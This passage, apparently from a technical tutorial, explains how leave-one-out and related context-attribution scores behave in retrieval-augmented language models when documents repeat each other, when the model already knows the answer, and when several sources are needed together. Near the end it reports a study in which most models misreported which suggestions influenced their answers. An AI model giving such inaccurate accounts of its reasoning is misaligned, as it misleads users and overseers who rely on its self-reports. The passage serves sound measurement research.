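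Yan and colleagues compared hiding the top-ranked source with hiding a random source as a control. In questions about documents, hiding the top-ranked source lowered Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's average log-probability per token by 0.31, against 0.03 for a random source. For MiniCPM-o 4.5, the falls were 0.15 and 0.08, so a user who looked only at the 0.15 would overestimate how much the top-ranked source mattered. However, about a fifth of the sources in these questions contained relevant evidence, so some of the random controls removed useful information. The researchers also matched the number of sources but not their length, although an image takes up far more tokens than a short passage. A source that the investigator has read and knows to be irrelevant makes a better control.

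Finally, the investigator can repeat the removal with another replacement, such as unrelated text of the same length. The scores will probably change, and *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* advises comparing results only from the same kind of replacement. The ranking is more informative. If A comes first after both deletion and replacement, its position probably doesn't depend on how the investigator removed it. If a document scores highly under only one method, the investigator should check the altered prompt for a broken reference or a misleading replacement before attributing the answer to that document.

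## Why do documents that repeat each other all score near zero?

The checks in the previous section catch side effects of a removal. A leave-one-out score can also mislead when the removal has no side effects at all, because another document may contain the same information. Suppose the system finds two documents about the Alder Bridge. One is the county history, document A. The other is a tourist-board page, document A2, which also gives 1931 as the opening year. The model answers "1931", with these new invented probabilities:

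| Documents in the context | Probability of "1931" | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| A and A2 | 0.90 | −0.105 |
| A only | 0.88 | −0.128 |
| A2 only | 0.88 | −0.128 |
| Neither | 0.09 | −2.408 |

Removing A lowers the log-probability from −0.105 to −0.128, so A scores 0.02. A2 also scores 0.02. The newspaper report on deck repairs in the earlier example had the same score, and it didn't contain the year. But removing A and A2 together lowers the log-probability by 2.30, which was A's score when it was the only document with the year. Someone who saw only the two scores would conclude that the model had hardly used A and A2, although it would rarely have answered "1931" without them.

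The two scores add up to only 0.04 because each removal leaves the other copy in place. Removing A2 causes a drop of 0.02 while A is present and 2.28 once A is gone. Leave-one-out removal never measures the larger drop because it always starts from the full context.

A low score therefore shows that a source was not necessary given the other sources, but the model may still have used it. Abbas and colleagues observe that when the evidence is redundant, the fall is small regardless of which source led the model to make the claim.

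### More copies, paraphrases and partial overlap

Further copies make the problem worse. Suppose a third document also gives the year, and the probability of "1931" is 0.91 with all three:

| Copies removed | Probability of "1931" | Total fall in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | |
| One | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Two | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| All three | 0.09 | 2.31 |

With m copies, an investigator can remove any m − 1 of them and see almost no change. Adding the second copy causes the largest drop in A's leave-one-out score, from 2.28 to 0.02, even though it makes the answer slightly more secure.

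Documents can repeat each other without sharing any wording. A page that says "Cars have crossed the Alder Bridge since 1931" can replace document A almost as well as a word-for-word duplicate, and so can a table of county bridges with their opening years. Software that deletes duplicate text before it reaches the model will therefore miss many of these repeats.

Partial overlap lowers a score without bringing it to zero. If A2 says only that the bridge opened "in the early 1930s", the model might give "1931" a probability of 0.30 without A. A then scores log(0.90/0.30) = 1.10, about half of what it would score if A2 gave no date. The score also depends on how easily the model can use the copy. If A2 is a badly scanned page from which the model gets the right year only 60% of the time, A scores 0.41. A is the same in both cases, and its score differs only because A2 is a better or worse replacement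 for it.

### How often this happens, and what it does to real models

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, looked for repeated facts in two sets of questions about long documents with charts and tables. In MMLongBench-Doc, each question concerns one PDF. For 19.5% of the questions in the main sample, the PDF also stated a required fact somewhere other than the location the dataset lists as evidence. In a larger pooled sample, the rate was highest for financial reports, at 54%, because they give the same figure in several statements. The rate for tutorial slides was 4%. About half of the copies were in a different format from the listed evidence, typically a sentence that restated a value from a chart.

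Retrieved documents repeat each other even more, since a search for relevant passages tends to find several that contain the answer. In MMDocRAG, where each question comes with 15 retrieved passages and images, 52% of the questions had a fact with two or more supporting sources. Claude, an AI model, labelled the copies in both datasets. Two human reviewers checked 60 of the questions and found that its errors were mostly missed copies, so the true rates may be higher.

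Yuan and colleagues then tested what happens when somebody hides only one copy. They gave four models six pages from a document, always including the listed evidence and, where the fact had copies on other pages, at least one of those. They covered the lines that stated the fact with grey boxes, or replaced them with a marker for the model that reads only text. The table gives the share of correct answers that stayed correct:

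| Model | Fact has copies, one location hidden | Fact has copies, all locations hidden | Fact has no known copy, its location hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 31% | 16% |
| InternVL3-8B | 77% | 31% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 53% | 33% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76% | 20% | 11% |

Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of the answers with copies were unaffected when the listed location was hidden but became wrong when every known location was hidden. A test that hides only one location would have missed the dependence in all of these cases. Hiding random lines of the same total area changed only 4% to 10% of answers, so the boxes covering the text don't in themselves explain the result.

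The samples are small, with 25 to 32 correct answers per model in the first two columns, and the 95% interval for Qwen2.5-VL-7B's figure of 55% runs from 37% to 75%. Some facts also stayed visible in a logo or picture after the researchers covered the text. This probably makes the measured gap too small, because answers based on those facts can stay correct under both kinds of masking.

The experiment measured whether answers stayed correct, not how far their log-probability fell, and the copies occurred naturally. A more direct test would add copies one at a time and record the leave-one-out scores. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) has suitable materials. It gives a model exact copies of a document, paraphrases of it, or independent documents with the same answer, all about fictional people and events that cannot have appeared in the model's training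 data. But it grades the answers and does not measure the effect of removing a document.

### Overdetermination

Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when it has two or more causes, each sufficient on its own. Such outcomes are an old problem for the view that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) illustrates the problem with an election. If Mr. B beats Mr. G by 6 votes to 5, each of his six voters was decisive. If he wins 11–0, no single vote made a difference, so on this view none of the votes caused his win.

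Chockler and Halpern's solution is to look for other circumstances in which the vote would have been decisive. Building on a definition of causation by Halpern and Judea Pearl, they give each cause a degree of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + k)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the cause decisive. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides to make the result 6–5, so k is 5 and each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. In the 6–5 election, k is 0 and each of the winner's voters has a responsibility of 1. Anything that is not a cause has a responsibility of 0.

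Applying this to documents requires a rule for what counts as decisive, because log-probabilities change by degrees. One option is to reuse the threshold of 0.69, at which a removal halves the answer's probability. Removing A isn't decisive while A2 is present. Once A2 is gone, the answer's probability is 0.88 with A and 0.09 without it, so A becomes decisive after one other change. Both documents therefore have a responsibility of 1/2. With m copies, the investigator must remove the other m − 1 before the remaining copy becomes decisive, so each copy has a responsibility of 1/m.

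A document that never becomes decisive, such as the walking guide in the earlier example, has a responsibility of 0. Responsibility can therefore distinguish a copy from an irrelevant document, which leave-one-out removal cannot do. But it doesn't measure how much a document affects the answer, and the values need not add up to 1. For example, the six winning voters in the 6–5 election have a total responsibility of 6.

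Chockler and Halpern also use the measure for fault tolerance. If a system needs a condition to hold at some point and the condition holds in three states, each state has a responsibility of 1/3, and the system still works if any two fail. Similarly, the answer about the bridge stays the same if either document alone is removed. This redundancy is reassuring if the county history and the tourist board found the date independently, but much less so if one copied it from the other.

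Finding k can take a lot of computation because the investigator may have to try many combinations of removals. Chockler and Halpern show that the problem is hard in general, so for long contexts the definition is more useful for thinking about low scores than for computing a score.

Another of their examples shows why removing documents can't reveal which of two documents that repeat each other produced the answer. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. Most people would say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't. A causal model that records only who threw and whether the bottle broke treats the two throws alike and gives each a responsibility of 1/2. To single out Suzy, the model must also record whose rock hit the bottle.

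In the bridge example, the model may have copied the year from A without using A2, or it may have combined the two. The four probabilities would be the same either way. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has this limit, since hiding every copy can show that an answer depends on a fact, but not which copy the model used. Finding that out would require evidence from inside the model.

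### Removing several sources at once

The most direct remedy is to group sources that state the same fact and remove them together. For A and A2, this gives the full 2.30. The right group is hard to find, however. The score falls back to nearly zero if even one copy is left out, and it includes the effects of other information if the group is too broad. The side effects of removal also grow with the amount of text removed.

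Yuan and colleagues tried to find the copies automatically. Their system first has a model write the fact in one sentence and list its key strings, such as a number or a name. It then collects passages that contain a key string or that a keyword search ranks highly. The model reads these passages one at a time and decides whether each states the same fact with the same value. The system then hides the original passage and all the passages that the model accepted.

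On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B and Qwen3-4B, this reduced the share of surviving answers from 76–86% to 32–38%. Hiding whole blocks of text around every annotated copy reduced the share to 20–24%, so the automatic system achieved about 78% of the possible reduction. It did less well on GPT-6.1 Sol, where 69% of answers survived. Across whole documents, it found only about half of the pages with copies.

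Hiding every block that contained a key string, without checking what the block said, reduced survival even further, to between 8% and 21%. But it hid three times as much text, and only 27% of the extra blocks contained a copy, compared with 61% with the check. A number such as "41%" can appear in many places with unrelated meanings. The cruder method may be good enough for finding out whether an answer depends on a fact at all, but it is a poor way to identify the sources involved.

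An investigator who doesn't want to judge which sources are similar can remove every possible pair. This finds A and A2 even if one is a sentence and the other a table. Any pair that includes an indispensable document will have a high score, so the investigator needs to compare each pair's score with the separate scores of its two members. For A and A2, the comparison is between 2.30 and 0.04.

Removing sources in pairs doesn't help when there are three copies, since one always remains, and removing them in triples doesn't help when there are four. Removing larger groups also takes many more runs. A HotpotQA question with 41 sentences needs 41 runs to remove each sentence alone, 820 to remove every pair and 10,660 to remove every triple.

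Removing sources at random takes less computation and still removes some copies together. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' regression method removes about half of the sources each time, so with two copies, about a quarter of its runs remove both. Yuan and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-4B and found that the listed passage received about a third as much credit when other passages repeated the fact as when none did. All the copies together received about as much credit as a single unrepeated passage.

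A greedy search removes sources one at a time. It calculates every leave-one-out score, removes the source with the highest score, and repeats this with the remaining sources until the answer becomes unlikely. A and A2 tie in the first round. If the search removes A first, A2 scores 2.28 in the next round, so the search finds both. Unlike removing pairs, this works for any number of copies. Even if the search continues until no sources are left, 41 sentences require at most 861 leave-one-out scores.

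A greedy search is least reliable at the start. While two or more copies remain, they all score close to zero, so a rounding error or a shift in position can determine which source the search removes next. It may remove several irrelevant sources before it reaches the last copy. The scores also depend on the order of removal, because the last copy removed gets nearly all the credit. A greedy search can therefore find a set of sources whose removal changes the answer, but its scores are unsuitable for ranking the sources in that set. To find irrelevant sources in the set, the investigator can put each one back by itself and check whether the answer recovers.

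### Testing a source on its own

Putting a source back by itself tests whether it is sufficient for the answer, whereas leave-one-out removal tests whether it is necessary. The NESS test from legal theory, proposed by the legal scholar Richard Wright, combines the two ideas. It counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Document A passes because the set containing only A is sufficient for the answer, and removing A leaves that set empty. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares the NESS test with Halpern's own account of causation.

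To measure sufficiency, the investigator starts from an empty context and adds one source:

sufficiency score of A = v({A}) − v(∅) = −0.128 − (−2.408) = 2.28

A2 also scores 2.28. With ten copies, each would still score 2.28, since the other copies are absent from the prompt. The method needs one run for each source and one for the empty context, and the runs are fast because the prompts are short.

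The two kinds of score fail in different cases:

| Source | Score when removed from the full context | Score when added to an empty context |
|---|---|---|
| The only one with the fact | High | High |
| One of several copies | Near zero | High |
| Has the fact, but the model overlooked it in the full context | Near zero | High |
| Useful only together with another source | High | Low |
| Irrelevant | Near zero | Near zero |

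A high sufficiency score shows that the model could have taken the answer from a source, not that it did. Pirenne, Lambrechts and colleagues point out in *Contributive Attribution for Question Answering via Tree-based Context Pruning* that a model may miss a fact in a long context and find it in a shorter one. The scores can't distinguish a source containing such a fact from one of several copies. Sources that the model can use only together score low even if it used them, because they are added one at a time and never appear in the same prompt. The sum of the sufficiency scores can also exceed the sources' combined effect. The scores for A and A2 sum to 4.56, but the two documents together raise the log-probability by only 2.30.

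### Measures that combine necessity and sufficiency

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, used both tests to improve the citations that a model attaches to its own statements. Let r be a statement, C the full context and E the set of sentences that the model cites. The necessity part is the fall in log-probability when the cited sentences are removed, and the sufficiency part is the change when only they are kept:

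necessity = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

sufficiency = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

The reward is the sum of the two. The term for the full context cancels, which leaves

reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

In the bridge example, citing only A gives a reward of 0, because A alone and A2 alone make the answer equally likely. Citing both gives 2.30. If an irrelevant document were added to the context, citing only that document would give about −2.30. A single copy therefore scores well above an irrelevant source, but the reward is high only when the citation includes every copy. This is useful for finding out what the answer depended on. With ten copies, though, the highest reward would require citing all ten, and someone who only wants to check the year might prefer a single link.

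Chuang and colleagues tested the reward on LongCite-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to cite sentences. For each statement, the model proposed up to ten citations, and the system kept the one with the highest reward. On HotpotQA, the quality of the citations, measured by an F1 score that balances missing and superfluous citations, changed as follows:

| How the system chose among the citations | F1 |
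|---|---|
| The model's original citation | 64.1 |
| Longest citation | 65.1 |
| Necessity only | 66.6 |
| Sufficiency only | 67.0 |
| Both | 68.8 |

The combined reward did better than either of its parts. Choosing the longest citation gave only a modest gain, which suggests that length explains little of the improvement. Across the five datasets of LongBench-Cite, choosing by the combined reward raised the average F1 from 73.8 to 77.5. Training the model on the preferred citations and then choosing among new ones raised it to 79.1.

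GPT-4o graded the citations by whether the cited sentences supported the statement, so these scores don't establish that the citations identify causes. The method can also select only from citations the model proposes, and the model proposed, on average, fewer than five different citations per statement. If none of these includes both A and A2, the method cannot select the complete set.

TreeFinder, the method that Pirenne and colleagues developed, combines the same two tests in a different way. For a piece of context r, it calculates

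α × [v(C without r) − v(∅)] + (1 − α) × [v(C) − v(r)]

where lower values are better. The first bracket is zero if removing r has the same effect as removing everything. The second is zero if r alone supports the answer as well as the full context does. Pirenne and colleagues set α to 0.25, which gives sufficiency three times the weight of necessity.

For document A in the bridge example, the brackets are 2.28 and 0.02, and their weighted total is 0.59. A and A2 together score 0, the ideal value, and an irrelevant document would score 2.30. Only the sufficiency part makes a single copy easy to distinguish from an irrelevant document. With α set to 1, the copy would score 2.28 and the irrelevant document 2.30, so the two would again be hard to tell apart.

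To avoid scoring every sentence, TreeFinder divides the context into about six chunks, keeps the best three, divides those and repeats until each chunk is a single sentence. If both copies are in the same chunk, that chunk scores well at first because it contains both. Once the copies are in separate chunks, each scores 0.59. If four chunks contain a copy, TreeFinder must drop at least one. It stops examining the dropped chunk but leaves it in the context, where it can still support the answer when another copy is removed.

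TracLLM, an earlier method, permanently deletes the chunks it rejects. If it deletes A2, the effect of removing A rises from 0.02 to 2.28. This gives A a clear score, but A2 can no longer appear in the result.

These consequences follow from the formula and the search procedure. Experiments by Pirenne and colleagues on one 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model offer some indirect support for relying on sufficiency. When they set α to 0, so that only sufficiency counted, the ranking of sentences barely changed on HotpotQA or on questions that drew on distant parts of a long text, and the search ran two to eight times faster. On LongBench v2, a set of harder questions about long documents, the method needed both parts of the measure. However, the researchers compared each ranking with one they produced by computing their own measure for every sentence, so the experiments test the search more than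 the measure.

Someone with access to a model's probabilities can reasonably calculate both the leave-one-out score and the sufficiency score of every source. Sources with a low leave-one-out score and a high sufficiency score are possible copies, and removing all of them together tests whether the answer depended on what they share. For 41 sentences this takes about 85 runs, far fewer than removing every pair. The procedure can still fail if the model learned the opening year in training, because removing sources from the prompt does not remove that knowledge.

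## What does a low score show when the model may already know the answer?

In the earlier examples, the model was unlikely to answer "1931" without the documents. Suppose instead that the Alder Bridge is well known and the model learned its opening year in training. Document A is again the only document with the year. The invented probabilities are now:

| Documents in the context | Probability of "1931" | Fall in log-probability |
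|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.90 | |
| B and C | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.06 |

The model's parametric knowledge acts like a duplicate of document A that the investigator cannot delete. A's leave-one-out score is only 0.05, and deleting the whole context lowers the log-probability by only 0.06. Testing A alone doesn't help either, because the model can still give the year when the context is empty. If the probability with A alone is 0.89, A's sufficiency score is also 0.05. On both tests, A scores much like the irrelevant walking guide, even though A is the only document that contains the answer.

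A document's score also falls when the model already partly knows the answer. Suppose the model gives "1931" a probability of 0.90 with document A in the context. A scores 4.50 if that probability drops to 0.01 without it, but only 0.69 if it drops to 0.45. By the threshold Cohen-Wang and colleagues use, A no longer counts as relevant if the probability without it is above 0.45. The same document may therefore score lower with a newer model that learned more in training.

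### Three explanations for one low score

A low score for document A has at least three possible explanations. The model may have taken the year from A but been able to produce it without A. It may have ignored A and answered from memory. Or another document may have supplied the year.

Removing the whole context helps to test the last explanation because it deletes every copy at once, and it takes only one extra run. When A and A2 both gave the year and the model hadn't learned it in training, removing both lowered the log-probability by 2.30. A large fall like this shows that the model needed at least one of the documents. If the fall is only 0.06, the model didn't need any of them, though it may still have used one.

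If the prompt tells the model to answer only from the documents, the investigator should repeat the test without that instruction, because the answer's probability can also fall sharply when removing a source makes the model more likely to refuse.

### What happens to the scores when a model learns the text

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* tests this effect by teaching three models new material through fine-tuning (further training) on a collection of cybersecurity texts. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions without context rose from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3 8B.

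The context for each of 1,987 questions combined six passages. Three came from the fine-tuning texts and counted as known. The other three came from a separate collection kept out of the fine-tuning and counted as unknown. GPT-4o helped select relevant passages and joined them into one document.

Three of the four attribution methods tested use the log-probability of the answer, and one of these approximates leave-one-out removal. All three tended to give lower scores after fine-tuning. The fourth method uses the model's internal representations, and its scores changed only slightly.

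The researchers also tried to use the scores to identify the known passages. For leave-one-out, they labelled a passage unknown if its score was at least a sixth of the sum of the positive scores, and known otherwise. All four methods used a rule of this kind and got about half of the labels right, as guessing would. The best method got 52% right.

This shows how ambiguous a low score is, but the test is harsh because the rule treats every low score as a sign of prior knowledge. An unknown passage also scores low if it is irrelevant or repeats another passage. Some "unknown" passages may also have been in the models' original training data. Even perfect labels would show only which passages a model had seen before, not which ones it used for its answer.

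### Replacing a fact with a false one

Removal can't easily show whether the model used its memory or the documents, because both lead to the same answer. An investigator can test this by changing 1931 to 1934 throughout the documents and asking the question again. The model followed the documents if it now answers "1934" and relied on memory if it still answers "1931".

Abbas and colleagues gave each of six models 800 factual questions, with five retrieved passages per question. When a number, often a year, appeared in both the answer and the passages, they replaced it with a false one in every passage and title, a method they call counterfactual value substitution. They skipped numbers that also appeared in the question, and discarded new answers that left unclear which value was the model's answer.

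| Model | Answers from memory | Answers that objected to the false value |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 25.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 0.9% |

The first column of percentages excludes the discarded answers, while the second counts all edited cases. Among the Qwen models, the share of answers from memory generally rises with size, but the smaller Llama model has a higher share than the largest Qwen model. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory still cited a passage, even though the edited passages no longer contained the value.

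These rates also depend on the size of the edit. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers attributed to memory was 4.6% when the false year was 2 to 5 years from the true one, 8.2% at 18 to 40 years and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. But the model wrote its original answers before any edit, so the size of the edit cannot affect where those answers came from. In some of the cases attributed to memory, the model may have read the passage and rejected an implausible date. Abbas and colleagues accept that their method measures resistance to contradicting evidence, and consider the smallest edits the closest to a test of origin.

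Answers that object to the passage are harder to classify. Qwen2.5-14B, asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, gave the false year 2029 from the passages but added that the dates seemed unusually high and could be an error. Such answers contain the false value, the value from the model's memory and a doubt about the source. Abbas and colleagues count them as answers from context. Excluding them would raise the share of the model's answers that come from memory from 13.3% to 20.0%. Human annotators often disagreed with this choice. They checked 120 of the model's answers, and their majority differed from the automatic label on 20. In 15 of those, the model had followed the passage while objecting to it. Smaller edits are a sensible default because they reduced the rate of objections from 25.7% to 7.9%, but they don't eliminate them.

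Replacement has some advantages over removal because it barely changes the length of the prompt and leaves the documents in order. It also works when other documents contain copies, as long as the investigator edits all of them. A missed copy can distort the result considerably. In an earlier version of the experiment, Abbas and colleagues left the titles unedited, so a model could read the true year in a heading and appear to have remembered it. Correcting this lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

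Replacement also requires a fact that the investigator can change. About 70% of the answers to the factual questions contained a suitable number, but only 16.5% of the answers in a set of long explanations did. More fundamentally, the edit introduces a conflict between the document and what the model already knows, so replacement tests which of them the model follows. Removal tests whether the model could have given its answer without the document.

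### How well removal scores predict the results of replacement

Replacement requires a new answer for every fact tested, so Abbas and colleagues examined whether faster scores could predict which answers replacement would label as coming from memory. They measured this by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a score correctly orders a randomly chosen answer from memory and a randomly chosen answer from context. For a removal score, the answer from memory should have the smaller fall. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

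| Method | Range over six models | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a passage supports the answer | 0.452–0.553 | 0.51 |
| Leave-one-out, largest fall for any passage | 0.541–0.667 | 0.61 |
| Removing the whole context, scored over the sentence | 0.619–0.751 | 0.70 |
| Removing the whole context, scored at the disputed value | 0.697–0.877 | 0.79 |

The last row uses the change in the model's uncertainty about the next token at the point where the value appears. The Jensen-Shannon divergence there did equally well, with a mean of 0.79. In three of the rows, the top of the range comes from Qwen2.5-0.5B, which gave only six answers from memory, so the means are more informative than the extremes.

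On Qwen2.5-7B, leave-one-out had an AUROC of 0.541, so it ordered about 54 of every 100 pairs correctly. The regression method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.507 on the same model, even with 64 random removals per answer.

Abbas and colleagues attribute the weak results to the fact that deleting a passage removes its support for every possible value at once, without making the model choose between two of them. The fall can then be small whichever source the model used, as with duplicate documents.

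Scoring the whole sentence dilutes the effect further, because only one of roughly a dozen tokens carries the disputed value. Scoring that token alone helps, but only if you know which token it is. When the method had to search all the numbers in an answer for the most suspicious one, its AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.760 to 0.668.

Even the best of these scores mainly detects whether the model can answer without context. Qwen2.5-7B could give the original value without any context for 220 of the claims. After the edit, it still gave that value for 29 of them and gave the false passage's value for the other 191, so a model's ability to answer without its documents is poor evidence that it didn't use them. Among the 220 claims, the score at the disputed value had an AUROC of only 0.651.

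None of the scores was accurate enough to use as a warning. At most 45% of the answers that Abbas and colleagues flagged came from memory, no matter how few they flagged, so more than half of the warnings would have been false alarms.

### Evidence from inside the model

Removing a source may change the model's internal states even when the answer stays the same. Yu and colleagues gave nine models Wikipedia passages and compared the models' internal states with and without each one. They wanted to distinguish passages from before March 2017, which the models had probably seen in training, from passages written after February 2018.

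Methods based on the probability the model assigned to the passage had AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.60. Comparing the model's outputs with and without the passage did about as badly, with a mean AUROC of 0.58. Comparing internal states gave AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.95. On another dataset, where the two groups of passages differed in origin, the results fell to chance.

The better results show that the internal states contain information about something related to training, but a model can still read a passage it has seen before. Yu and colleagues state that their method doesn't identify the source of an individual answer. The labels are also doubtful, because the models date from 2024 and their training data may include many of the later passages.

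Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, came closer to testing the source itself. They first checked whether a model could recall a name from a Wikipedia passage without seeing the passage. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage so that the model had to use its memory. Otherwise, they left the name in so that the model had to read it.

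Simple classifiers trained on the internal states of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters distinguished the two cases with F1 scores of up to 0.96. Classifiers given only the prompt text reached about 0.65 to 0.68, so differences in wording explain part of the result but not most of it.

Brink and colleagues avoided false passages because, they argue, tests based on conflict conflate where an answer came from with how the model resolves a disagreement. Qwen2.5-7B's results changed with the size of the edit in a way that supports this criticism. But their own labels rely on only one source being available. When a document and the model's memory both contain the year, as in the bridge example, there is no such label to check the classifier against.

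### When a low score is the right answer

Cohen-Wang and colleagues argue that a document should score low if the model didn't need it. If the model would have written "1931" without document A, the document made no difference, even though it supports the answer. They acknowledge that users may find the low score unintuitive.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* argues instead that a passage supporting a correct answer should keep its score after the model learns the same fact. For leave-one-out removal, Cohen-Wang and colleagues have the better argument, because the score describes one model's behaviour, and that behaviour changes when the model learns the fact. But they also say that in these cases the model does not rely on the context. A low score cannot establish that, because the model may have read the year in document A while also knowing it.

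Users often want to know whether they would have received the same answer without supplying the information, and a low score does indicate that they would have. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Did the Model Use That?* why this matters when a user suggests an answer. The model's agreement is a second opinion if it would have given that answer anyway, but adds no evidence if it gives the answer only because the user suggested it.

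Zhou and colleagues test whether a suggestion influenced a model's answer by removing the suggestion and asking the question four more times. They count the suggestion as influential if the model agreed with it and gives the same answer at most once without it. If the model gives that answer at least three times, they count the suggestion as non-influential, but they note that it may still have reinforced the answer internally.

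If the model learned 1931 from document A during training, its memory and the document are a single piece of evidence, so their agreement is no extra reason to believe the answer.

Asking a model what influenced its answer is no substitute for the removal test. Zhou and colleagues asked eleven leading models to name any information their answers depended on. Nine named influential suggestions in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71% of cases, but it also named 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference to its answer.

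A low-scoring document can still be good evidence for 1931, so a system that discards such documents may throw away the page a reader needs to check the answer. A low score also does not show whether the model would follow a correction to the document. Someone who maintains the documents can test this better by making a small, plausible edit and asking the question again.

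## What happens when an answer needs several sources together?

When documents repeat each other, their leave-one-out scores add up to less than the effect of removing them all. When an answer needs two documents together, the scores add up to more. Suppose someone asks where the architect of the Alder Bridge was born. Document D, a council record, names the architect as Ruth Calder. Document E, a dictionary of engineers, says that Ruth Calder was born in Dundee but doesn't mention the bridge. The model answers "Dundee", with these invented probabilities:

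| Documents in the context | Probability of "Dundee" | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| D and E | 0.80 | −0.223 |
| D only | 0.10 | −2.303 |
| E only | 0.10 | −2.303 |
| Neither | 0.05 | −2.996 |

Removing either document makes the answer eight times less likely, so each has a leave-one-out score of 2.08, and the two scores sum to 4.16. But removing both makes the answer only sixteen times less likely, which gives a score of 2.77. The sum is too high because the model needs D to identify the person and E to find that person's birthplace. Removing either document breaks this chain, so each score includes the loss of the whole chain, and adding them counts that loss twice.

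Each score is valid by itself, and a reader can correctly conclude from them that the answer needs both documents, but adding the scores together is a mistake.

A document's score also depends on whether the search found the other document the answer needs. If the context contains D but not E, removing D lowers the log-probability by only 0.69, a third of its score when E is present. This situation is common. In *Retrieval from Within*, Hoffer, Blau and colleagues (2026) distinguish a passage that links the question to the next step, like D, from the passage that contains the answer, like E, which often shares little wording with the question. On HotpotQA, a search based on similarity to the question ranked both passages in its top ten for 54.3% of questions. Their method, which ranks passages using the answering model's attention, did so for 64.1%.

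This dependence between sources also matters when choosing documents. In *Modeling Contextual Passage Utility for Multihop Question Answering*, Jain and Garimella (2025) object to methods that rate each passage's usefulness separately, and train a small model to take the other passages into account.

### Defining the interaction

The interaction between two sources is the amount by which their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects:

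interaction = v({D, E}) − v({D}) − v({E}) + v(∅) = −0.223 + 2.303 + 2.303 − 2.996 = 1.39

Adding D to an empty context doubles the probability of "Dundee", but adding D when E is already there multiplies it by eight. The second factor is four times the first, and the natural logarithm of four is 1.39.

The sum of the leave-one-out scores also exceeds the joint effect by 1.39, because it counts the interaction twice. The sufficiency scores, measured from an empty context, are 0.69 each, and their sum falls short of the joint effect by the same amount because it leaves the interaction out. Listing the interaction separately gives 0.69 for D, 0.69 for E and 1.39 for the pair, which add up to the joint effect of 2.77.

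A positive interaction means the sources are complementary, and a negative one usually means they are redundant. For A and A2, which both gave the year 1931, the interaction is −2.26. However, a negative value can also mean that one input suppresses the effect of the other, according to *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), which applies the same formula to the inputs of robot control systems. For example, two documents can each make an answer more likely on its own but cast doubt on each other when the model sees both.

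The sign convention varies. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026), a comparison of search methods, uses a related measure called interaction information, where positive values indicate redundancy and negative values indicate complementarity.

If the context contains other documents, the definition has to say which of them are present. Let S be a set of sources other than D and E. The interaction given S is

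v(S with D and E) − v(S with D) − v(S with E) + v(S)

Suppose the search also finds document F, a magazine profile with the sentence "Dundee-born Ruth Calder designed the Alder Bridge." The probability of "Dundee" is 0.88 with F alone, 0.89 with F and either D or E, and 0.90 with all three. The interaction between D and E is still 1.39 without F, but it is almost exactly zero with F, because F already contains the whole chain. Whether D and E interact therefore depends on what other documents are in the context.

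### The result depends on the scale

Suppose that F is absent again and that either document alone gives "Dundee" a probability of 0.20 instead of 0.10. Each document now multiplies the original 0.05 by four, and the two together multiply it by sixteen. In log-probability the effects add up exactly and the interaction is zero. In probability it is

0.80 − 0.20 − 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.45

because each document alone adds 15 percentage points, while both together add 75. An investigator who used probabilities would call the documents strongly complementary, and one who used log-probabilities would say that they don't interact. Both would be describing the same four runs of the model.

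A third scale is the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which Cohen-Wang and colleagues use in their regression. The three scales compare as follows, with the probability for both documents fixed at 0.80 and for neither at 0.05:

| Probability with either document alone | Interaction in log-probability | Interaction in probability | Interaction in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.39 | 0.65 | 2.84 |
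| 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 1.21 |
| 0.25 | −0.45 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

In the last row, even the sign of the interaction differs. Each document alone multiplies the probability by five, so the effects would add up in log-probability only if both together gave a probability of 1.25. Because a probability can't exceed 1, the interaction must be negative on this scale whatever the documents contain, so the negative sign isn't evidence that D and E contain the same information.

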